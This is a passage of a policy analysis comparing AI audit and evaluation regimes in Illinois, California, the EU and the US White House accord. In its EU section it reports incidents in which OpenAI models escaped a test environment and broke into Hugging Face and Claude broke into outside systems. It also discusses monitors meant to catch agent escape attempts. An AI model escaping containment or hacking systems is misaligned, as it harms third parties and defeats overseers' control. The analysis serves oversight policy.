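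The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, though the Act bars fees that depend on the result. The Act sets no limit on how long an auditor can keep the same client, requires no cooling-off period and does not expressly ban the auditor from selling the client other services. It does not define "financial interest". Owning the developer's shares would clearly count, but a large consulting contract or free use of the developer's models, which METR accepts, might not.

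### Supporters and their reasons

The NYU Stern center tells critics that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will encourage people to develop standards and expertise. It considers the audit's narrow scope an advantage for now, because experts still disagree about how to measure safety. It suggests that Illinois publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, and wants other states to set substantive standards for the frameworks.

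Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that the law was a positive development but set a low baseline. He worries that its modest requirements could become the long-term norm.

OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's reasons in *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, published in the Daily Herald. She wrote that, with audits, the state would not have to rely on companies "simply asserting" that they had complied. She also called the law "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules one at a time and so build momentum for a federal law.

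The second reason is easier to connect to OpenAI's commercial interests, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes the state campaign as the company's backup after the industry's push for favourable federal legislation stalled. Illinois lawmakers estimate that their state, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of AI start-ups, complained that the audits undermined the plan for three states to share a framework.

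OpenAI's argument for audits could be right even though the company has an interest in uniform rules. But it already publishes a safety framework, and an annual check against its own framework is much less demanding than a check against a standard set by someone else.

A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois requirements. The Act lets a developer follow designated federal rules instead, but only if they require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement may make the Illinois law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws.

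## California: a register and a state credential for AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws that regulate AI auditors. Neither obliges a developer to hire one, whereas Illinois requires audits but does not accredit auditors. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of auditors, with rules on how they must work. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors who can show expertise in judging AI risks. An auditor that holds it is called an independent verification organization (IVO). California's Government Operations Agency runs both schemes.

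### Who has to register

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The law applies to AI of every kind, so many registered auditors may never examine a frontier model. SB 53, a 2025 law, requires frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an auditor that checks whether a developer followed its framework would have to register.

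Other outside work on frontier models may not meet the definition. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon measures the model, not the company's controls. METR's reviews assess a company's argument about risk, and might or might not qualify. SB 813 shares the definition. An earlier version of the bill would have covered audits of whether a model met the minimum safety or security requirements in state law, but legislators replaced this with the narrower wording about controls.

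Registration is easy. The auditor pays a fee and provides its contact details, any certifications, a list of the California laws it audits under and a description of its services in 500 words or fewer. It must submit its operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency does not test the auditor's competence, and must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must show their registration number on all their advertising, and customers could easily mistake the number for an endorsement.

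### Rules for registered auditors

A registered auditor may not audit a company if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not "by itself" count as such an interest, so the company can choose and pay its auditor, as in Illinois. The words "by itself" may still let the agency object if, say, one client provides most of an auditor's income. The agency can also adopt stricter professional standards later.

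Auditors may not review their own work, including any system or process they materially designed, built or operated for the client. This rule would have stopped Arthur Andersen from checking the internal audits it had done for Enron.

The law also restricts staff moves between developers and auditors, though less than an earlier draft did. An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if they worked for the client in the previous 12 months in a job with material responsibility for the subject of that audit. An engineer who ran a developer's biological tests and left in March could not audit those tests until the following March, but could audit the company's cybersecurity straight away.

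An individual also may not seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. The earlier draft banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them apply as soon as the audit ends. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a one-year rule for auditors who move to a client, at least for top executive jobs. The lack of a waiting period matters in AI because developers pay so well that an auditor might go easy on one in the hope of a job.

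The auditor's report must cover:

- the scope and aims of the audit
- the results, with the documents needed to support them
- ways to fix each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the company followed its own safety standards, as far as they are within the audit's scope
- the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in evidence or access

The last item is the most useful for a frontier audit. A developer's contract may prevent an evaluator from disclosing what it was not allowed to see, but a registered auditor must disclose this in the report. However, the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. Neither the state nor the public automatically receives a copy, so a developer could keep an unfavorable report private. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years, and the agency can obtain information from the auditor during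 an investigation.

### Accountants and enforcement

Licensed accountants and their firms must register too, but if they follow their profession's own standards, the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence, competence and the contents of reports. Their reports must still address the subjects the law lists. This treatment could make the register attractive to the large accounting firms, which already dominate audits of online platforms in the EU.

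There are reasons to exempt accountants, who already have detailed independence rules and a regulator that can take away their licences. Their attestation standards also distinguish an examination, which gives reasonable assurance, from a review, which gives limited assurance. AB 1405 does not require other auditors to state how much assurance they are giving. But an accountant's training does not cover how a model might hide an ability, so the state is relying on firms to recognise when they need to hire someone with that expertise.

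Enforcement depends on complaints of misconduct, which anyone can submit through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate. AB 1405 sets no fines, but the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, and it can refer the case to the Attorney General. If an accountant breaks the rules, the agency notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

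The law also does not provide for routine inspections like those of the PCAOB. A company is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient, and outsiders may never see the report, so complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff. The law forbids auditors from silencing or retaliating against employees who report violations.

### What the IVO credential adds

Unlike the register, which records who is in business as an auditor, the IVO credential is meant to show that an auditor is competent to assess AI risk. Under SB 813, an applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider at least whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the client's control.

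An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds include false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. Including cybersecurity is sensible because a frontier auditor may hold secrets worth stealing.

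SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but it also lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. Legislators probably wanted to open the credential to organisations like METR that evaluate risk but do not check legal compliance. The agency will have to resolve this apparent conflict when it writes the criteria.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and discloses any changes in its governance or funding that could affect its independence. For instance, an IVO that began taking large donations from a developer's executives would have to disclose them.

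The annual report gives legislators information about the IVO but does not have to include anything the IVO found out about AI models. An earlier version would have required IVOs to report on whether existing evaluations and safeguards were adequate for the risks they observed. That could have shown legislators the state of AI safety across the industry without naming any client.

### An audit as evidence in court

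SB 813 does not require any company to undergo an audit or engage an IVO. The main incentive it offers is that, in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

A developer sued over a cyberattack by its model could therefore cite the audit as evidence that it had been careful. The court would weigh the audit alongside the other evidence and could still find the company liable. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a summary for businesses, concludes that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability.

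It could also do the reverse. The clause applies to an audit whatever its result, and does not limit its use to the defence. If the auditor had warned that the model's safeguards were weak and the developer released it anyway, the injured person's lawyers would want the court to read the report. A cautious company lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to commission an audit.

The clause can apply even if the auditor isn't an IVO, but the audit must follow a standard identified under SB 813. The clause will probably have little effect until the agency has identified such standards.

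### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. Legislators replaced its entire text with a plan for private AI certifiers, then revised that plan several times.

| Stage | Who would oversee the private bodies | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version | The Attorney General, who would designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time | Certification is an affirmative defence |
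| Next version | The Attorney General | Certification creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| Later versions | A new state commission on AI standards and safety | No protection mentioned in the official summaries |
| Final law | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

An affirmative defence is a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant can prove it. A developer whose model had a valid certificate at the time of an injury could have escaped liability even if the injured person proved that the developer had been careless. The presumption in the next version was weaker, because the injured person could rebut it with evidence. The presumption might have made little difference in an ordinary negligence case, where the injured person already has to prove carelessness.

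Supporters of a shield can point out that audits are expensive and that companies have little reason to volunteer for them. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $500 million, an expected cost of $10 million a year. A certificate that defeated any such claim would be worth up to $10 million a year. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderately deep audit at $1 million or more. An audit that only reduced the chance of losing by a tenth would be worth $1 million a year, which might not cover the fee. A shield would also reassure companies that fear an audit report could be used against them.

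The same figures also support the opposing argument. A certified developer would no longer have a $10 million incentive to prevent harms that the certifier had overlooked. It would also have an incentive to look for the least demanding certifier, and Gujarat's pollution auditors are an example of what can happen when companies choose who checks them. If a certifier made a mistake, people injured by the certified model would bear the losses. A certificate can also remain legally valid after engineers have changed the system it describes.

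The first AI version had some protection against lenient certifiers. The Attorney General would have had to approve each certifier's plan for reducing risk, and certifiers would have had to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. This might have worked if the Attorney General's staff could tell a good plan from a bad one. A shield is much easier to justify when the state can check the certifiers' work, and nobody had yet built that capacity in California.

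The state commission would have been a step towards it. One version of the bill had the commission develop standards for AI audits. Under the final law, the agency instead identifies existing standards, with help from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know things that the state does not, but their employers would benefit from undemanding standards.

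Fathom, one of AVERI's donors, sponsored the bill, which in California means that it backed the bill as an outside group. Senator Jerry McNerney, the legislator who carried the bill, was its author. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* reports Fathom's statement that legislators voted "overwhelmingly" for the bill. Legislators kept Fathom's central idea of private verifiers with a state credential, but removed most of the reward for using them.

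### The governor's executive order

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to carry them out faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites reports that AI agents had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and that people had apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
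|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and application procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered audits takes effect | 1 January 2029 | Not mentioned |

The order does not change the ban, presumably because a governor can tell an agency to work faster but cannot alter when a law starts to bind private companies. For 13 months, auditors will be able to register but will not have to. The order also sets no date for designating the first IVO.

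The new dates could help Illinois, where mandatory audits begin on 1 January 2028. An IVO credential from California would be useful evidence that an auditor has the competence Illinois requires, though Illinois does not have to accept it.

The order also told the agency to consult national experts and submit recommendations by 16 November on at least four possible changes to the law:

- requiring large frontier developers to have IVOs on site for periodic audits and evaluations
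- requiring independent verification of their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would keep testing
- widening the definition of the safety incidents that companies must report

### The November recommendations

The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and the governor promoted it two days later. The four outside experts included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on AI regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

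*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that would require independent verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. The governor's proposals do not specify whether verifiers would work inside the companies. "Ongoing" oversight could mean working permanently in a company's offices or having regular access from elsewhere, and the difference affects what verifiers notice and how friendly they become with the staff.

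Under the recommendations, the state would also set minimum requirements, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests. The executive order had raised the possibility of letting an IVO decide which standards were adequate. With state minimums, developers could no longer pass an audit simply by keeping their own weak promises.

State officials would receive the IVOs' findings unredacted. In Illinois, by contrast, a developer can redact an audit report even when the state requests it. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the California plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would also have to prove that they complied, and that a court could stop those that failed to do so from developing models further. He considers this reasonable because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for embedded evaluators with broad access. If companies had to prove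 compliance, missing evidence would count against them. At present, a developer that withholds its records from auditors may get no opinion, which could suit it better than an unfavorable one.

The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that was not independent or competent enough. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, instead of letting developers hire them. Assigning them this way would resemble the Gujarat reform.

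Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". METR takes no payment for its reviews, so assigning auditors and pooling fees would not remove this pressure by themselves. A legal right to see the models and records would reduce it more.

Another proposal is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. A small surcharge would probably do little harm if audits were compulsory, but in a voluntary system it would discourage the audits that the state is trying to promote.

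The report deals only with catastrophic risk, but it argues that licensed auditors would later make it easier to test for other harms, such as discrimination. The licensing system could plausibly help with this, but measuring bias in hiring requires different experts from testing a model's knowledge of pathogens.

### What implementation would require

Six days before the state's report, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published a guide to carrying out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to rules that may soon be out of date. But it concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI, better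 information about serious incidents and a response to AI that can automate AI research.

According to the Carnegie report, important early choices include which companies the law should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. The level of detail largely determines what an auditor can do, since even the best IVO would find little to check in a vague framework.

Wiblin warns that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every frontier developer in depth, and that state agencies need money to set standards and license evaluators. AB 1405 limits registration fees to the cost of running the register, and the agency can spend the fees only when the Legislature approves.

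The Carnegie report's list of contributors suggests how small the field is. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and welcomed the state's recommendations in that role. Another now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which the agency consulted on those recommendations, and one of the advisers has moved to OpenAI. The best argument for California's lenient rule may be that a strict cooling-off period, though it would limit such moves for auditors, would also shrink a pool of experts that is already too small.

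None of the November recommendations is law. The Legislature returns on 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed the plans for standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin expects companies to challenge parts of any new law in court, perhaps by arguing that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it effective immediately. A bill passed in a special session would need a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

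## The EU AI Act: outside evaluators and the Commission's own inspections

California's November recommendations would give state officials the unredacted findings of independent verifiers. The European Union's AI Act already provides for part of this. Developers of the most advanced models can meet some of their duties by having outside evaluators test each model and sending the regulator a report with almost no redactions. Since 2 August 2026, the regulator has also been able to demand access to a model and test it.

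The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act's strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, falls into this category. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Their statement appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the rules.

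### When a developer must use outside evaluators

The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves out most of the detail. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies that detail. The Code is voluntary. Signing and following it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but is not conclusive proof. Other companies must show compliance by other means.

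Before releasing a model, a signatory must assess at least four systemic risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It runs its own tests and, with two exceptions, must also have qualified independent outsiders test the model.

One exception applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model on the risk in question. The new model's benchmark scores must be roughly the same or lower, and the company must not know of any difference that would materially increase the risk. This spares companies from commissioning new tests after a trivial update.

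However, an exempt model can apparently serve as the reference for the next one if the company completed the rest of the assessment. If ten successive models each scored 3% higher than the one before, and the company judged each increase to be minor, the tenth would score 34% higher than the model that outsiders had tested. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can also be a reference, even if no outsider tested it, unless there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

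The other exception applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start the search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the company sets the terms it offers them, so it could end up exempt because good evaluators turned those terms down.

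### Qualifications, independence and access

An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect trade secrets. To count as independent, it must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reach its conclusions free of the developer's control.

This definition allows a developer to pay an evaluator, provided the evaluator does not depend on the developer. An evaluator that earns 5% of its income from a developer would probably qualify and one that earns 60% probably would not, but the Code sets no threshold. It also sets no cooling-off period.

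The Code provides for more access than most evaluators have had under their contracts with developers. Evaluators should get access, "as appropriate", to the model's internal calculations, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get the system prompt, relevant training data, earlier test results and enough computing power. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The phrase "as appropriate" allows a developer to offer less, and the developer may take security risks into account.

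The Code also requires signatories to give a suitable number of researchers free access to test a model after its release, and bars them from retaliating against researchers who test responsibly for publishing what they find. Signatories may not delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The Code sets no such limit for evaluators who test a model before release, so a contract could still require the developer's approval to publish.

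The Code requires an outside evaluator to test the model, but it does not require an audit. The company itself reviews whether it has followed its safety framework, at least once every 12 months. In Illinois, an independent auditor will have to check whether the company has followed its framework.

### The Model Report and the public summary

A signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The only redactions it may make are those that national security laws require. The report must include:

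- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold
- all test results relevant to the systemic risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each test
- the access and resources that outside evaluators received
- any available reports by those evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the reasons for choosing them
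- if no outsider tested the model, the reason why an exception applied

The AI Office can therefore learn about limits on access that evaluators' contracts might bar them from disclosing publicly. The report must describe the access evaluators received, but it does not have to mention access they requested but did not get.

Five examples show officials how a test worked but are too few to reveal much about rare behaviour. If a model did something alarming in 5% of its answers, five random examples would contain no instance of it 77% of the time. The Office can ask for a larger sample, and would need one to check the company's interpretation of the results.

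The company must update the report if something materially undermines its safety argument, such as a serious incident or a change in the model's abilities. For its most capable models, it must generally send an update at least every six months. These rules resemble AVERI's proposal for audit conclusions that expire. But the AI Office does not have to approve a report before the model goes on sale, and it may let a company acting in good faith deliver most of the report up to 15 business days late.

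The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms, but it does not have to include the outside evaluators' reports.

### Who signed the Code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies and other organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories probably have no model that the safety chapter covers. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Act still applies to any model they offer in the EU that meets the definition of systemic risk, but they have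 not committed to the Code's terms on outside evaluators.

### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, instead of relying on the developer's evaluators. It can do this, for example, if the company's documents are not enough to show compliance. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure.

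The Commission may demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that runs it. It may also demand access to everything the developer's employees can see, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The developer must not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that staff cannot see which questions the inspectors are asking. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed this power because a developer that watched the tests could adjust the model's behaviour. Google's double-blind pilot sought the same secrecy through special hardware. The Commission can order it instead, but would then have to check that the logging had stopped.

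The Commission revised its March draft before adopting the regulation in July. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* quotes the draft's terms on access, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes its terms on logging.

| | Draft, March 2026 | Adopted regulation, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Weights, source code, infrastructure and all levels of access that employees have | The same list, but access "is not limited to" what employees have |
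| Deadline for giving access | Not among the details each decision had to specify | Each decision must set one |
| Logs of the Commission's tests | Company may have to disable and remove logging | Company may have to disable logging, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation |
| Experts' declaration of interests | Not required | Required |
| Publication of findings | No rule | No rule |
| Length of an evaluation | No rule | No rule |

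The adopted text kept the broad access and became somewhat stricter about conflicts of interest.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies the expert. The company may object to an expert, and the Commission may dismiss one whose independence is in serious doubt. The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel, who advise it on AI and must be independent of all AI providers, according to the panel's rules on EUR-Lex.

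Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, considers these rules weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency, for instance, excludes experts who have worked for a drug company in the past three years. But until August 2028, Uuk would let recent industry employees become evaluators, because so few other people are qualified.

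Uuk also wanted to bar experts from joining an AI provider for 12 months after their appointment, but the adopted regulation has no such rule. If a company hires lawyers or technical experts to read the Commission's case file, however, the regulation requires them to report any job they take with that company or its competitors within three years of the investigation.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

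### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of them covered independent external evaluations, along with security and the monitoring of released models. The Commission did not name the recipients.

Attention later focused on incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins by Claude during its misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

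OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office later found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests.

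The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their risk assessments. It sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had not fined either company or announced an inspection of their models.

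### Whether the Act covers research and testing

The Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that some lawyers argue the Act therefore does not apply.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply while a company is testing a model. In the official's view, they start to apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This would allow the Commission to punish an escape, but it is poorly suited to preventing one, because the duty to contain the model would begin only after it had escaped.

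Bloomberg's sources described a different argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument, since it requires developers to assess and reduce risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Both companies signed the Code, which also covers development before release, so it is harder for them to object that the Commission's expectations are new. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, and a court may have to decide how the exemption and Article 55 apply together.

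The answer affects more than these two cases. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to inspect models that developers use only internally, no matter how broad its powers are over models on sale.

### What an inspection adds, and its limits

The Commission's main advantage over a hired auditor is that the developer cannot choose it, dismiss it or prevent it from reaching an unfavourable conclusion. The Commission can also compare Model Reports from competing companies, which METR was reluctant to do in its Frontier Risk Report. But the Commission does not have to inspect any particular model, so its powers do not guarantee the regular scrutiny that a yearly audit would provide.

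The Commission may also lack the staff. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and for the Commission to raise pay and hire faster, as the UK's AI Security Institute had done. By May 2026, before the Commission's powers took effect, the UK institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model, though no law required Anthropic to allow it. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model and still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now order access, but it still needs people who can use that access. Appointing outside experts will help only partly, because developers and other governments want to hire the same people.

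The procedure is slow compared with the industry's pace. The Commission received its latest answers about the summer's incidents four months after OpenAI first disclosed one. If it opens proceedings and reaches preliminary findings, the companies will have at least 21 days to respond before it can impose a fine. By then they may have replaced the models involved.

The Commission also faces political pressure. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. The Commission does not depend on OpenAI or Anthropic for money, but it may hesitate to penalise them if it fears American retaliation.

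The Commission also has no duty to publish the results of an evaluation, so the public might never learn what inspectors found, even if they studied a model's weights for months. Uuk proposed publishing a redacted summary of each evaluation, but the final regulation does not require it. Illinois, by contrast, will require developers to publish a redacted audit report.

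## The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to open its models to inspectors. In the United States, federal checks on frontier models have so far been voluntary. President Trump and six technology executives signed the latest arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind.) The accord commits the executives' companies to hire outside auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make audits compulsory for the largest developers and send the most important findings to a federal official.

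### Four commitments and their deadlines

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that each company would:

- run internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from breaking into computer systems
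- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- work with an independent external "auditor or evaluator" that also assesses whether the controls work
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive the reports

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

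The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to judge the companies against. That gives an auditor time to learn how the company works, and perhaps to point out that a draft standard is too vague to check. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be reviewing its own work.

Anthropic may already have met its commitment under the accord, which allows an evaluator in place of an auditor. A team from METR has had employee-like access to the company since October.

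### What "operating as intended" means

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page accord. The outside auditor is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether they are good enough.

Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch 60% of an agent's attempts to escape a test environment, and the auditor confirms that it does. The monitor is operating as intended, but an agent that made ten attempts would still have a better than 99% chance of getting past it at least once, assuming the monitor's misses were independent of one another.

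The narrow question is still worth asking. Anthropic had intended its cybersecurity tests to be isolated, so an auditor who checked the settings could have reported the error that let its models get into outside systems.

A bold auditor might also read the phrase more broadly. The accord says the controls should ensure that models do not hack into systems, so the auditor could treat that outcome as the intention and check whether the controls achieve it. But the company negotiates the contract and can insist on the narrower reading.

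The accord also leaves most other terms of an audit open. It requires independence without defining it, and it does not specify what the auditor may see or whether the conclusion should give limited or reasonable assurance. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company has no duty to show the report to the government or the public. The committee could protect an auditor from managers who dislike its findings, as audit committees are meant to do in financial auditing, but it could also keep a damaging report to itself.

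The December statement makes the auditor's role less clear. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the companies' agreement to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". An auditor that monitored model safety would be part of the system it was supposed to assess. The wording may just be imprecise, but the contracts will have to define the auditor's role.

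### The case for self-policing and the objections

Trump told reporters the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. The signatories say in the accord that they will carry out the controls and audits even if no law requires them, and that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

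The best argument for this approach is speed. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, whereas the audits Illinois requires do not begin until 2028. Companies can also revise a voluntary control as soon as their models change. The drawback is that a signatory can miss a deadline or hire a weak auditor without penalty.

Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and independent review of their work.

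Firms like Schellman would profit from such rules, which might exclude small evaluators that understand models well but lack accreditation. Her reading of the text is still accurate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method.

The signatories could fill some of these gaps themselves, since they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer general standards, which would leave the auditor less to check.

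### What a company could buy today

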